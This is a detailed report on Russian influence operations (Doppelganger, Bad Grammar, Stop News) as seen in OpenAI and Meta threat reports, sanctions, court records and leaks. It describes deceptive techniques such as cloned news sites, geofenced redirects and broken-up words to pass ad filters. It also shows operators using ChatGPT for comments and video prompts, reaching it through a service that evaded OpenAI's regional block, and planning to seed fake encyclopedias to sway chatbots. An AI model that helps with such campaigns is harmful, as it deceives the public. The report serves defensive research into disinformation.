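# Russian influence operations in OpenAI's threat reports, 2024 to 2026

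## Doppelganger and its attribution before OpenAI's first report (2022 to early 2024)

An influence operation is a deceptive attempt to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political groups and marketing firms working for clients all run them. Since May 2024, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has published case studies of operations that used its models, many of them run by Russian operators. The best known of the Russian operations, Doppelganger, began in the spring of 2022, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and became notorious for cloning European news sites. By the time OpenAI first wrote about it, researchers, a social media company and several governments had spent most of two years working out who ran it.

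Some definitions of influence operations do not require secrecy. In a handbook for investigators that Jackson and Smith (2022) introduce, three members of Twitter's integrity team describe influence operations as manipulation of the relationship between people and their information environment to affect real-world outcomes. Venezuela's pro-government hashtag campaigns, in which citizens take part under their real names in return for rewards, fit this definition but not a narrower one that requires secrecy.

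No single investigator sees a whole operation. An AI company sees the prompts its users type and the text or images its models return, but it usually cannot follow the output once someone copies it elsewhere. A social platform sees accounts, the traces their owners leave and who paid for advertising, but not planning that happens off the platform, where the Twitter team found that organisers of copy-and-paste campaigns often coordinate. Outside researchers work from public material such as domain registrations, hosting records, posts and some platforms' advertising libraries. Governments can add intelligence and financial records but seldom publish them, so outsiders have to take much of what governments conclude on trust.

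### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI assesses how far an operation spread separately from who ran it, using a scale that Ben Nimmo, one of its investigators, designed before he joined the company. *The Breakout Scale*, which the Brookings Institution published in 2020, sorts influence operations into six categories. Nimmo later led threat intelligence at Meta, and he now applies the scale to the cases OpenAI chooses to publish.

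The scale is based on how many platforms carry the material and how many communities it reaches. A community here means a group of like-minded people who get their news from a common source, such as the members of a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. The definitions below come from the Brookings paper, and the examples come from the essay Nimmo later wrote for the handbook.

| Category | How far the material travels | Example |
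|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Twitter bots that retweet one another while no other user retweets them |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually without any response from real users |
| Three | Several communities on several social media platforms | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation, in late 2020, when influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Britain and Venezuela picked up its posts |
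| Four | Mainstream media amplify it | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets by accounts of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm |
| Five | Celebrities or political candidates amplify it | Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, presenting trade documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | Pakistan's government summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event staged by Indian Chronicles, an operation that lasted fifteen years |

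Secondary Infektion appears twice because a category describes an operation at one point in time. Nimmo advises rating each episode of a long campaign separately, so Secondary Infektion usually rates as Category Two but reached Category Five once. In the later essay, he also reworded Category Six to include operations that pose a credible risk of a real-world effect.

He says explicitly that the scale measures potential impact. An operation fails if nobody sees it, but it may reach many people without changing any minds. A later critique, *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, accepts the scale for operations that seek to go viral but finds it less useful for those that do not depend on wide exposure.

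### How the sites and redirects worked

Doppelganger's operators first bought web addresses that resembled those of real newspapers. They either changed the ending, replacing the .de of the German tabloid *Bild* with .asia, .vip or .work, or altered a single letter. Publishers could not realistically buy their names under every ending, since more than 1,500 were on sale. *Doppelganger* (Alaphilippe, Machado et al., 2022), the report by the research group EU DisinfoLab that gave the operation its name, listed 56 such domains, most of them imitating German outlets.

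Next the operators copied the newspapers' design. Qurium's *Under the hood of a Doppelgänger*, the companion study by a Swedish digital forensics foundation, found that the clones loaded parts of their pages from the real newspapers' servers. The forgery opened only from the full link to a particular article, and a reader who typed in the clone's address without the article path landed on the real newspaper.

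An invented outlet, Reliable Russian News, ran alongside the clones. It changed its name to Reliable Recent News (RRN) in the spring of 2022. EU DisinfoLab linked it to the clones because the same Facebook pages advertised and copied material from both.

The sites also reused one another's material. In July 2022 a clone of the news agency RBC-Ukraine asked its readers whether they would rather live in Poland, Ukraine or Russia. Less than two weeks later a clone of *Bild* carried a video reporting that 68% of Ukrainian respondents wanted to live in Russia. When Qurium inspected similar polls on another *Bild* clone, it found that the results added up to 95% and had been written into the page's source code before anyone had voted.

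Readers reached the forged article through a chain of redirects. A link on Facebook led first to a small script on one of the clones. The script was part of Keitaro, a commercial tracking program from an Estonian company. Advertisers use Keitaro to count clicks and send different visitors to different pages. The script identified each visitor's country from their IP address. It sent visitors in Germany to the article, which might be on a second clone. For example, one link on a fake *Tagesspiegel* led to a fake *Neues Deutschland*. Visitors from other countries were sent to "Old Sultan", a fairy tale by the Brothers Grimm.

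This technique, geofencing, shows a page only to visitors from the target country, which also hides it from most investigators. Qurium's staff discovered the geofencing only after they found an open file directory on a fake *Frankfurter Allgemeine* site and realised they needed a German IP address to reach the articles in it. Keitaro's makers told EU DisinfoLab that their licence prohibits such use and that they deactivate accounts when they receive evidence of it.

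By July 2024, Qurium (2024) was describing a four-stage architecture. The first stage consisted of expendable front domains, which the operators advertised on social media and used mainly to forward readers to an intermediary domain. When a platform blocked a front domain, the operators lost one inexpensive address, but the site behind it stayed online.

Operators also used disposable Facebook pages for promotion, creating them in bulk and abandoning each after a single post or advertisement. Pages in one batch were named "Open opinion" in German, French, Italian and Latvian, while those in another were named with English synonyms for "beautiful". Operators also used fake profiles with AI-generated faces to post links in comments on other pages. EU DisinfoLab counted at least 12 advertising campaigns, and KION, a Californian broadcaster, citing Meta's findings, reported that the network had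 spent more than $100,000 on Facebook and Instagram ads.

The spending produced very little genuine engagement. Most of the engagement that EU DisinfoLab could find came from fake likes the operators had paid for. Real users left mocking comments, including one that congratulated a page on its bonus of 800 rubles. Doppelganger was active on many platforms but had hardly any genuine audience, which is the pattern of a Category Two operation.

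Doppelganger continued after it was exposed. Michigan Public (2023) reported that in August 2023 Meta ranked it as the largest and most persistent Russian operation the company had seen since 2017, and had blocked more than 2,000 of its domains within a year. By then the operators were also imitating NATO, the German police and the Polish and Ukrainian governments, but they still drew little engagement from real users.

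### Three claims about responsibility

Accounts of Doppelganger often merge three claims that each need their own evidence: that the operation is Russian, that a particular company ran it, and that the Kremlin directed it. In *Recapping Our 2022 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements*, Nimmo and Agranovich (2022) counted 34 covert networks that Meta had traced to Russia since 2017, some run by people linked to military intelligence and others by marketing firms. The distinction also matters in practice, since Jackson and Smith warn that a mistaken attribution can lead a government to impose sanctions on false grounds.

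German journalists at T-Online and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found the first pieces of the campaign in the summer of 2022. EU DisinfoLab and Qurium published the first broad investigation on 27 September. Their best evidence was that the fake sites shared hosting locations, security certificates and a way of naming video files, from which Qurium concluded that one actor operated them all.

The evidence pointing to Russia was weaker. The operators had bought some domains through a Russian registrar. Their videos had Russian file names, one of which seemed to abbreviate "Moscow", and one computer used for editing was set to GMT+8, the time zone of Irkutsk in Siberia. But the operators had also used the American registrars GoDaddy and Namecheap, Beijing is also in GMT+8, and anyone can set a computer to Russian. The articles were consistently pro-Russian, but a forger would have copied that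 first. Alaphilippe and colleagues called the network "Russia-based" on their opening page, but they declined to make a formal attribution and could not entirely exclude a false flag, meaning an operation staged to look like somebody else's.

The operation's staff used Keitaro to track every fake article as a separate campaign, which suggested that they had to report results to a supervisor or a client. Qurium said it could only speculate about why they had chosen this program, but it supposed that they knew the advertising business, a guess that later evidence supported.

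Meta had access to internal account data and found far more of the network than outside researchers had. According to DFRLab's *Russia-based Facebook operation targeted Europe with anti-Ukraine messaging* (2022), the lab had found six Facebook pages in August. Starting from these and others that German media had identified, Meta uncovered 1,633 accounts and 703 pages. In *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From China and Russia*, Nimmo and Agranovich (2022) announced the takedown on the same day that EU DisinfoLab published its report. They wrote that the network "originated in Russia" but did not name a company or government.

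On 15 December 2022, Meta updated that announcement to say that its investigators had linked the network to two companies in Russia, Structura National Technologies (an information technology firm) and Social Design Agency (a marketing and political consulting firm). Meta (2022) added the same sentence to its third-quarter threat report, without evidence. Meta holds records of accounts and advertising payments, so it is well placed to make such a link, but readers have to take its word for it. Nimmo and Agranovich did not say who, if anyone, had hired the two firms, so Meta's attribution covers only the first two claims.

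The French government linked the campaign to the Russian state on 13 June 2023, when it published the findings of VIGINUM, the service it had set up in 2021 to detect foreign digital interference. VIGINUM had followed the campaign for more than a year and had found 355 domain names, according to European Pravda's *How Russia Falsifies Western News and Tries to Undermine Support for Ukraine* (2023). Since the end of May, the operators had also been imitating publications of the French Foreign Ministry. VIGINUM named the campaign after RRN, but CERT-EU, the computer security team of the EU institutions, treats RRN and Doppelganger as two names for the same operation.

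Catherine Colonna, the foreign minister, said that the Russian actors included government entities. According to EUvsDisinfo's *One of These Things is Not Like The Others* (2023), she said these entities had spread disinformation, and The Record reported that the ministry meant Russian embassies. Meta had noticed in 2022 that the Facebook pages of several Russian embassies occasionally amplified the articles. An embassy that shares a forged article takes part in the campaign, but this does not establish that Moscow commissioned the forgery.

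The European Union went further on 28 July 2023, when it sanctioned seven people and five organisations, including Structura and Social Design Agency. Cimpanu (2023), in *EU sanctions Russian disinformation network*, summarised the EU's position as being that Russian government bodies had helped create, run and spread the fakes. Their participation still leaves open who gave the orders. By early 2024, a French Foreign Ministry (2024) press file described Russia as hiding behind RRN.

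On 20 March 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned Social Design Agency and Structura, and their heads, Ilya Gambashidze and Nikolai Tupikin, for services to the Russian government in connection with the campaign. The Treasury thus identified the companies' client and became an official source for the claim of Kremlin direction, but it gave outsiders little evidence they could check. Such evidence became available only in September 2024, in leaked company files and US court records. That month the Justice Department described the campaigns as "Russian government-directed", as quoted by VOA.

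## Bad Grammar and Doppelganger in OpenAI's first report (May 2024) and the evidence that followed

On 30 May 2024 OpenAI published its first report on influence operations. The accompanying post, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), lists five operations that the company had disrupted in the previous three months. Two came from Russia: Doppelganger and a new operation that OpenAI called Bad Grammar. The other three came from China, Iran and a commercial firm in Israel. All five mixed AI output with older material, such as manually written text and recycled memes. OpenAI rated none above Category Two on the Breakout Scale.

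### Bad Grammar

OpenAI's *Bad Grammar* (2024) describes an operation that posted political comments on Telegram. The operators first used the models to debug code that would apparently automate posting there. They then generated short replies, in Russian or English, to specific posts in Telegram channels, and appear to have posted them from at least a dozen accounts. They still needed accounts and an audience, which the models did not provide.

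They tried to reach readers in Russia, Ukraine, Moldova, the Baltic states and the United States, mostly through a handful of channels. In a sample from February 2024, three channels accounted for twice as many attempted replies as the next ten combined. Two were the pro-Russian Slavyangrad and the English-language police_frequency. The third, SGTNewsNetwork, poses as a conservative American veteran, but Meta had traced it to Iran in November 2023.

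The operators asked the models to write the English comments as invented Americans from different demographic groups and both political camps. These characters complained about immigration or economic hardship and often concluded that the United States should stop supporting Ukraine. The prompts for the Russian comments relied more on themes than on characters. These comments typically accused the presidents of Ukraine and Moldova of corruption and of betraying their people to the West.

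Sometimes two of the invented commenters replied to the same post with opposite opinions. OpenAI noted that earlier Russian operations had done this too, and suggested that the aim might be to attract particular audiences or to promote division. After the terrorist attack in Moscow on 22 March 2024 and the detention of four Tajik nationals, the operators began using a new cluster (a group of accounts that investigators judge to be run together). Its comments called for unity between Tajiks and Russians and respect for Russian law.

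Very few of the operators' comments received a like or a reply, and their comments were usually a minority of the replies under a post. According to The Record's *OpenAI models used in nation-state influence campaigns, company says*, the operators also carelessly posted text that included the model's refusals. They also used the models for what look like private messages, and OpenAI concluded from the text that the other party was probably a cryptocurrency scammer.

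OpenAI put Bad Grammar in Category One because it was active on a single platform and nobody outside the network amplified it significantly. One could argue for Category Two because the comments appeared in channels with quite different readers, but the practical conclusion would be the same.

OpenAI linked the Bad Grammar accounts to "individuals from Russia", and The Record called the operators an unknown group. OpenAI has since republished the case study as a separate page, which still does not name a company, agency or person.

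### Doppelganger's four clusters

Others had described Doppelganger at length before OpenAI reported on it. OpenAI's *Operation "Doppelganger"* (2024) divides the banned accounts into four clusters, whose working methods differed enough to suggest separate teams.

The first cluster wrote short comments in English, French, German, Italian and Polish for X and the meme-sharing site 9GAG. The accompanying memes and videos do not appear to have come from OpenAI's models, and some of the memes were years old. On 9GAG, the operators used accounts with pictures of cats or celebrities and posted almost anywhere, including channels about pets and dating. After each post, three to five of their other accounts added "lol" or "hahaha". On X, most accounts made only one or two posts before the operators abandoned them. The comments on X included an odd-looking link, such as solarpanelfor.sale, which redirected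 readers to a Doppelganger site.

The operators still geofenced these sites, but they seem to have made a mistake in the settings, because some English, German and Polish articles opened only for visitors with a French IP address. OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, so the first cluster reached them through a service that helped people in Russia get around the restriction and was linked to Russian and Czech companies. OpenAI cut off that service's access.

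The second cluster used the models to translate articles from Russian into English and French. The Russian versions were apparently new texts, not copies of published articles, so the cluster used the models more to translate articles than to write them. Many of the translations appeared on rrn.media, the site of Reliable Recent News (RRN), and the same accounts generated short comments to promote them on social media.

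The third cluster worked only in French, generating, proofreading and correcting articles for another Doppelganger site, franceeteu.today. The fourth worked in German and used the models to turn text from grenzezank.com into short posts for a Facebook group and page of the same name.

Most of the published material portrayed Ukraine as weak, corrupt or close to defeat. The operators also asked for cartoons of prominent European politicians and critics of Russia, but the models refused.

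OpenAI found hardly any sign that real people liked the campaign's posts. Typical posts on 9GAG received 5 to 10 upvotes, mostly from accounts that also posted the campaign's material, and 15 to 200 downvotes. One comment about Ukraine and the US border, attached to a video about Gaza in the "Motor Vehicles" channel, got 11 upvotes and 93 downvotes. Real users had evidently seen these posts, and many called the accounts bots.

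On X, typical posts had around 1,000 shares but no likes or replies. When real people share a post, some of them and some of their followers usually like it or reply to it, whereas accounts programmed only to repost produce only shares. An account with one or two posts is also unlikely to find a thousand willing sharers. OpenAI considered the discrepancy wide enough to suggest fake amplification, but the numbers do not show whether the operators ran the sharing accounts themselves or paid someone else for the shares.

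OpenAI rated the activity Category Two because it appeared on several platforms but did not spread beyond its initial audience on any of them. The rating covers only the part of Doppelganger that used OpenAI's models.

### Meta's report of the same week

Meta published its own findings on Doppelganger that week. Franklin, Hundley and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Adversarial Threat Report* that the operators had largely given up their best-known methods on Facebook and Instagram, which were linking to cloned news sites and commenting on other people's posts. By April they had stopped trying to share links at all. They still bought advertisements, but to get past Meta's filters they broke up words, writing "U. kr. ai. n. e" for "Ukraine", or put invisible spaces between letters. This made the ads barely legible, and Meta's team wondered whether the operators were running them only to show that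 they had tried.

Meta was puzzled that the operators kept adding articles to their websites even though they no longer promoted them on Meta's apps, which suggested that readers were coming from elsewhere. X was one place where the operators were still looking for those readers, as the disguised links in OpenAI's first cluster show.

The two accounts do not fully agree. Franklin and colleagues reported that Doppelganger's invented brands were no longer present on Meta's apps, while OpenAI described a cluster that wrote posts for a Facebook group and page named after one of those brands. Timing may explain the difference, because OpenAI's report covered three months and Meta described the situation at the end of them. OpenAI could also see that someone had generated posts for Facebook, but it might not have known how long the page stayed up.

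The companies largely agreed about AI. Franklin and colleagues had found no new AI-based tactic that would stop them from disrupting a network. Their examples came from other operations, including AI-written comments by the Israeli network that OpenAI also exposed. Meta's head of threat investigations, Mike Dvilyanski, acknowledged that AI might let operators work faster or produce more. In remarks quoted in NDTV's *Meta Identifies Networks Pushing Deceptive Content Likely Generated By AI*, he added that it "hasn't really impacted our ability to detect them". Meta looks mainly at how accounts behave, and better-written comments don't hide the fact that an account is new.

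### From websites to companies

OpenAI attributed the banned accounts to Doppelganger because their material appeared on sites, or beside links to sites, that other investigators had repeatedly attributed to the operation. This is good evidence that the users were working for Doppelganger, but it does not identify their employer. OpenAI referred to "people acting on behalf of" Doppelganger, which could include freelancers, and did not name Social Design Agency or Structura in its case study.

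The last step depends on outside evidence. Meta had named the two companies in 2022, and the European Union and the US Treasury had since sanctioned them, but none of the three had published much of their evidence. On 4 September 2024 US prosecutors filed a far more detailed account to support the seizure of 32 internet domains. In the US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), an FBI agent drew on the companies' internal records and data from domain registrars.

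Unlike outside researchers, the FBI could demand records from the American registrars the operators had used. It found that four false identities had leased cloned domains, and that the great majority of their logins roughly matched business hours in Moscow. It also obtained at least 27 translation invoices sent to Social Design Agency. One, from December 2023, listed six files whose names matched articles on clones of *The Washington Post* and Fox News.

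The evidence of Kremlin direction came mainly from notes by Ilya Gambashidze, the head of Social Design Agency. Between April 2022 and April 2023 he recorded at least 20 meetings at the Presidential Administration. A participant he called "SVK" gave instructions and judged proposals. The agent identified SVK as Sergei Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff. According to a note from January 2023, the group had "reported to the President about the project".

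An affidavit of this kind only has to establish probable cause, and the names behind the initials are the agent's interpretation, but later evidence supports it. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes another set of files, which journalists obtained in 2026. The files include chats in which a user waits for approval from "SVK". A leaked spreadsheet identifies this user as Sofia Zakharova, a senior official in the administration. After a leak in 2024, she also demanded to know why Gambashidze had taken notes at closed meetings, a complaint that makes little sense unless the notes were real.

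The affidavit does not clearly link OpenAI's clusters to a single company. The agent wrote that Social Design Agency and Structura ran Doppelganger's cloned news sites, while ANO Dialog, a state-linked organisation that the Moscow city government founded in 2019, ran the sites with invented brands. The sites in OpenAI's case study had invented brands, so by this account the users might have worked for Dialog.

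In practice, the organisations overlapped. The same articles appeared on clones and brand sites, and the FBI found that a Social Design Agency employee had apparently used the same device as the email account of one brand, Journalisten Freikorps. An FBI agent also interpreted an early Social Design Agency plan as referring to RRN. The evidence supports the conclusion that OpenAI had banned people working for a network that these organisations ran together under Kremlin supervision, but it does not show which office any of the clusters worked from.

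### What the agency's files contain about AI, money and results

The documents in the affidavit help explain why a text generator would appeal to these operators. In a 26-page manual for a campaign aimed at Ukrainians, Social Design Agency called for ten comments and three social media teasers with each article of 2,000 to 5,000 characters. Another plan called for 60,000 comments a month in France and Germany combined. OpenAI's second cluster did much the same work, translating an article and then writing comments to promote it. The agency had been paying translators, although their invoices came to only thousands of dollars in total, according to the affidavit.

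The affidavit mentions AI more directly in connection with advertising. Records that Meta handed over under a warrant showed that Doppelganger had apparently used AI tools to make images and videos for ads attacking American politicians. OpenAI's models had refused to draw European politicians, but the operators evidently had other ways to make political images, so a refusal by one company's model hindered them only slightly.

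Less than two weeks after the domain seizures, a group of European news organisations published stories based on files leaked from the agency. Laine and Morozova (2024) described a promotional video in which Gambashidze wears a camouflage hoodie marked "Russian Ideological Troops" while captions advertise 300 media outlets and 20 think tanks. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Leak shows Russian agency working to boost Germany’s AfD* (2024), the agency wanted to increase German voters' "fear of the future" and strengthen the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD).

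FinChannel carried a report by Schemes, the investigative unit of Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service, on one of the successes the agency claimed in the files. The agency took credit for a meme mocking President Zelensky that Elon Musk shared on X and other users reshared 86,000 times. If the claim is true, this one item spread much further than anything in OpenAI's case study. But a company that depends on government contracts has an obvious reason to claim a popular meme as its own, so the agency's records are weak evidence for the claim.

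Thomas Rid, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University who studies disinformation, focused on this problem in his *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Lies Russia Tells Itself*, published on 30 September 2024. He argued that the agency exaggerated its achievements to its funders, and that its reports presented alarmed Western articles and government warnings about the campaign as proof that it was working.

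The affidavit contains an example of this. An internal document on foreign "countermeasures" listed 15 publications about Doppelganger, by Meta, *Le Monde*, *The Washington Post* and others, and concluded that Western countries were seriously worried by the project's effectiveness. Those who exposed Doppelganger had mostly found it ineffective. Meta's team had warned in May that operators who keep getting caught may use their notoriety to look more powerful than they are, either to justify their budgets or to undermine public trust. The team called this "perception hacking".

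The agency also collected posts from thousands of influencers and used dashboards to follow trends in public opinion. But a shift in opinion after a campaign does not show that the campaign caused it, particularly on subjects such as migration or the cost of living, which people have many other reasons to worry about.

The files leaked in 2026 show the same habit. Laine and colleagues found internal reports claiming more than 10 million views for a false story that Armenia's prime minister had bought a villa in Marseille, and more than 86 million for a similar story about Zelensky and a flat in Dubai. A report on the severed pig heads left outside mosques in and around Paris in September 2025 ended with a long list of the resulting news coverage.

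That last case also shows the limits of Rid's argument. The pig heads were real, and a Serbian court convicted three men over them. It remains uncertain who organised what, because the verdicts referred to Russian intelligence, while the leaked files point to Social Design Agency and the Presidential Administration, and many of the files have no clear author. James Pamment, a researcher at Lund University who has studied the agency, called the documents evidence of "a pattern of reckless escalation". An analyst at Hybrid CoE, a centre in Helsinki that advises EU and NATO governments, warned that the effects might take years to appear.

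Neither of them was answering Rid, and their concerns are compatible with his. An agency can inflate its view counts and still frighten a congregation. It may even be more tempted to do so if its client rewards headlines. Nobody can yet check the analyst's warning about long-term effects.

The new leak also shows an interest in influencing what chatbots say. osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections* summarises a report by the German news site t-online about plans for a Russia-friendly German copy of Wikipedia, partly intended to feed disinformation to systems like ChatGPT. Rid told t-online that he assumed the leak was genuine, while Germany's domestic intelligence service was still assessing it. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) also describes plans for reference sites and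 fake think tanks that would influence chatbots as well as people.

The Khodorkovsky blog's *Projects 2026* translates the planning file, which lists the agency's monthly targets. For the German encyclopedia, which already held over 200,000 pages, staff were to edit 100 articles, promote 200 in search engines and "train" six AI platforms on 500. The osna.fm summary gives 500 as the number of articles to edit, which seems to confuse two of these targets. The file does not explain what "training" means. The agency cannot train another company's model, so at most it can publish pages and hope that developers collect them or that a chatbot finds them in a web search. The figures are only targets, and the agency has a record of overstating its results.

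### Doppelganger after the bans

Neither OpenAI's bans nor the domain seizures stopped Doppelganger. The threat intelligence company Recorded Future reported in *Stimmen aus Moskau* (2025), published ten days before the German election of February 2025, that Social Design Agency typically tried to restore its operations within hours or days of a disruption. Since October 2024, Recorded Future had found eight new websites under seven German brand names. Kriminal Radar stoked fear of migrants, and Östlicher Wind ("Easterly Wind") addressed East Germans and promoted the AfD. The operators were also running new clones of *Der Spiegel* and *Welt*, had started posting on Bluesky, and were publishing RRN at a Turkish web address.

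The new sites attracted very few views or interactions. Recorded Future judged that Russian operations as a whole had very likely not meaningfully changed how Germans voted, though it thought one of them, Operation Overload, might still produce a story that reached a wide audience.

Doppelganger's most noticeable interruption came much later and without a public explanation. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), its daily activity on Meta's platforms stopped suddenly in late January 2026 and resumed in March, when it also began targeting Hungary ahead of the election there. By late May the operators were again concentrating on France and Germany. The same organisations had meanwhile started smaller campaigns alongside the original one. Social Design Agency was behind a network that used the old combination of redirects and geofencing to send readers in the EU and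 Ukraine to fake local news sites. About 1,300 accounts followed the network's pages. ANO Dialog, whose part in Doppelganger the FBI had described in 2024, ran another network aimed at Armenia's June election.

In May 2024, Meta listed a few scattered examples of AI use by covert networks. Every covert network in its 2026 report had used generative AI in some form, but Meta still found them through their behaviour and technical traces. The Armenian network had produced videos of invented people who matched their generated profile photos. Its pages had about 9,600 followers, and its Instagram accounts about 10,400.

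## Operations aimed at Africa, Britain and Germany (October 2024 to February 2026)

OpenAI rated neither Russian operation in its first report above Category Two on the Breakout Scale. In October 2024 it gave a Category Three rating to a new operation, Stop News, which ran invented news outlets for readers in Britain and French-speaking Africa. A year later it lowered that rating because French investigators and others had found that the main evidence for it was probably fake.

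### How Meta's report led to Stop News

Meta found the network first. In the company's second-quarter report, published in August 2024, Franklin and colleagues described 20 Facebook accounts, 14 pages and 9 Instagram accounts that promoted fictitious news websites. One of the sites, Euro Top News, claimed to be British and gave the address of *OK!* magazine and the VAT number of an unrelated digital marketing firm as its own.

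The sites mostly published what Meta believed were AI-written summaries of real articles from outlets including Fox News and Deutsche Welle. They also ran celebrity gossip and wikiHow articles among the political stories. The French material promoted closer ties with Russia and criticised France's presence in Africa, while the English material argued against support for Ukraine.

Meta also published the network's domain names and its accounts on X, YouTube and Telegram. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2024) began with these leads. Investigators at an AI company can use such a list to decide where to look for their models' output. Meta had listed two domains, and OpenAI listed four. OpenAI named the operation after the "newstop" brand that two of its four domains used.

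The operators generated articles, short comments for X and an unusually large number of images. They made these with DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, often as brightly coloured cartoons. OpenAI saw no attempt to pass the images off as photographs of real events and thought they were probably meant to attract attention, but the posts got few or no likes, comments or shares. For profile pictures, the operators often used generative adversarial networks, an older kind of AI whose invented faces have been common in influence operations since at least 2019.

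Much of the content was not political. British Talks, another of the sites, apparently published only news, sport and culture, and many of the French articles were about music in West Africa. Other French articles attacked France's organisation of the Olympic Games, a common subject of Russian operations since Russia was banned from competing.

The text in Russian gave the best clue to who was behind the accounts. The same users wrote advertising copy for businesses in and around St Petersburg, including the welcome page of a renovation company and an "official reply" to a customer's review. OpenAI had no indication that these businesses knew about the influence operation. It concluded that the activity came from Russia and looked like the work of a marketing company. This inference is reasonable, since an intelligence officer would have little reason to write such material, but it does not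 show which company was responsible. Meta did not name one either, though its report links a marketing firm called IMA Digital to a different Russian network, aimed at Georgia, Armenia and Azerbaijan.

Stop News had almost no audience on social media. Most of its X accounts had fewer than a hundred followers, and Meta counted about 2,100 on Facebook and Instagram together. OpenAI still put it in Category Three, mainly because its sites aimed at Britain had apparently formed "information partnerships" with a school in Wales, a church in Yorkshire and an association of chambers of commerce in California. OpenAI had not seen this in any other operation. According to notices on the partners' websites, the news site would publicise the organisation and in return could approach its members, for example through joint publications. If the notices were genuine, people in several unrelated communities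 had accepted the operation as a real news outlet. OpenAI said it did not know how the operators had arranged the partnerships or what they gained from them.

Two other cases OpenAI published that month are easy to mistake for Russian operations. In OpenAI's *Corrupt Comment* (2024), someone generated English comments attacking the foundation of the late Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and fake accounts on X posted them as replies to its members. OpenAI named no country of origin, though the target suggests a supporter of the Kremlin. The other case was an apparent error message from a Russian "troll" who had run out of ChatGPT credits while arguing for Donald Trump. According to OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024), someone had written the message by hand, with invalid code and the wrong model name, and the account holder was probably in the United States. Posts about the message spread at least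 a thousand times further than the original, and much further than anything Stop News had posted.

### A second attempt, with video

Stop News continued after Meta's takedown and OpenAI's bans. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a new set of accounts producing text for the same news brands. This time the operators generated few images. The French service VIGINUM had also noticed that their use of AI images "has fallen drastically" since Meta and OpenAI exposed them. The exposure may have made them cautious, or the bans may have made the images harder to get.

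They had turned to short news videos instead. Usually they pasted a long Russian text into ChatGPT and asked for a video script, then a French translation, and finally hashtags and a description to help the video rank in searches.

A more elaborate method used ChatGPT to prepare work for another company's video model:

1. The operators generated a video script in Russian.
2. They broke the script into pieces of two sentences.
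3. They asked ChatGPT to write a video prompt for each piece, so that each short stretch of narration had its own scene.
4. They asked ChatGPT to translate the whole script into French.

One video made this way praised Africa Corps, the Russian force that took over from the Wagner mercenary group in Africa. OpenAI could match the scenes to the prompts but could not confirm which company's model had produced them. One French caption said "ces" where it should have said "ses". The two words sound alike, and ChatGPT's translation had used the right one, so OpenAI inferred that someone had transcribed the caption from the soundtrack and that nobody with good French had checked it.

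Other videos featured an AI-generated newsreader, apparently also made with a tool that was not OpenAI's. Franklin and colleagues had already found such newsreaders on the operation's YouTube channels in 2024. OpenAI added an account of how the operators wrote the newsreaders' scripts.

The operators' main X account for Africa had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. The newsreader had more followers on a YouTube channel and a TikTok channel without the Stop News brand, about 1,900 on each. The YouTube channel's 50 videos had about 255,000 views in total, an average of 5,100, but individual videos ranged from 126 to 37,000 views, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). OpenAI found no sign that anyone had reshared the videos or that news media had cited them. The view counts don't show where the viewers were or how long they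 watched.

By then, VIGINUM and open-source researchers had found that the partnerships with the school, the church and the other organisations were probably fictitious. The operators had exploited technical flaws in the organisations' websites to add the notices without the administrators' knowledge, so the notices were not evidence that the organisations' members had ever dealt with the operation. Without the partnerships, Stop News was active on several platforms but had not significantly reached any real community, so OpenAI lowered its rating from Category Three to Category Two.

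### Whom VIGINUM holds responsible

EEAS's *African initiative* (2025) records that VIGINUM published its findings on 12 June 2025 in a joint technical report with the British Foreign Office and the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service. The report covers African Initiative, a Moscow news agency that works openly in Africa. VIGINUM calls the associated covert operation "AI-Freak", which is also the title of a talk by Hervé Letoqueux, VIGINUM's head of operations. NewsDay, a Zimbabwean newspaper, lists the Stop News site for French-speaking Africa as one of AI-Freak's outlets.

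The attribution has three levels: who ran the fake outlets, who hired them, and who directed that client. According to AFP's *Russia covertly targeted Africans with AI-generated posts*, VIGINUM thinks a web marketing company "likely" ran the outlets as a subcontractor of African Initiative. It considers African Initiative's activities "likely directed" by the Russian state, particularly the intelligence services. OpenAI's evidence supports only the first level, and VIGINUM had read OpenAI's report, so the two findings are not fully independent. Because VIGINUM calls both of the higher links "likely", the claim that Russian intelligence was behind a particular Stop News article is less certain than either link alone.

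Good evidence connects African Initiative with the Russian state. It began in September 2023, a month after the death of Yevgeny Prigozhin, who had led Wagner and funded the Internet Research Agency. Moscow was then looking to replace his operations in Africa. *The African Initiative* (Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports VIGINUM's finding that some of the organization's leaders have ties to Russian intelligence and others once belonged to Wagner. African Initiative holds press trips and runs journalism schools, and its Telegram channels have 70,000 subscribers. Britain sanctioned it in July 2025.

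VIGINUM's work may also explain the odd mix of content. AFP reports that the fake outlets ran several thousand articles, mostly about cinema, sport and music, apparently to get other media to link to them. Dozens of automated accounts posted links to the sites on blogs. Search engines treat links from established websites as a sign of quality, so a notice planted on a school's website could have served the same purpose, even if no pupil or parent read it.

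VIGINUM found that the fake sites had been inactive since December 2024, but OpenAI described activity well into 2025. The newsreader's earliest video in OpenAI's case study is from January 2025, so the operators may have moved from the websites to video channels, or revived the sites after VIGINUM finished its research.

### Helgoland Bite and the German election

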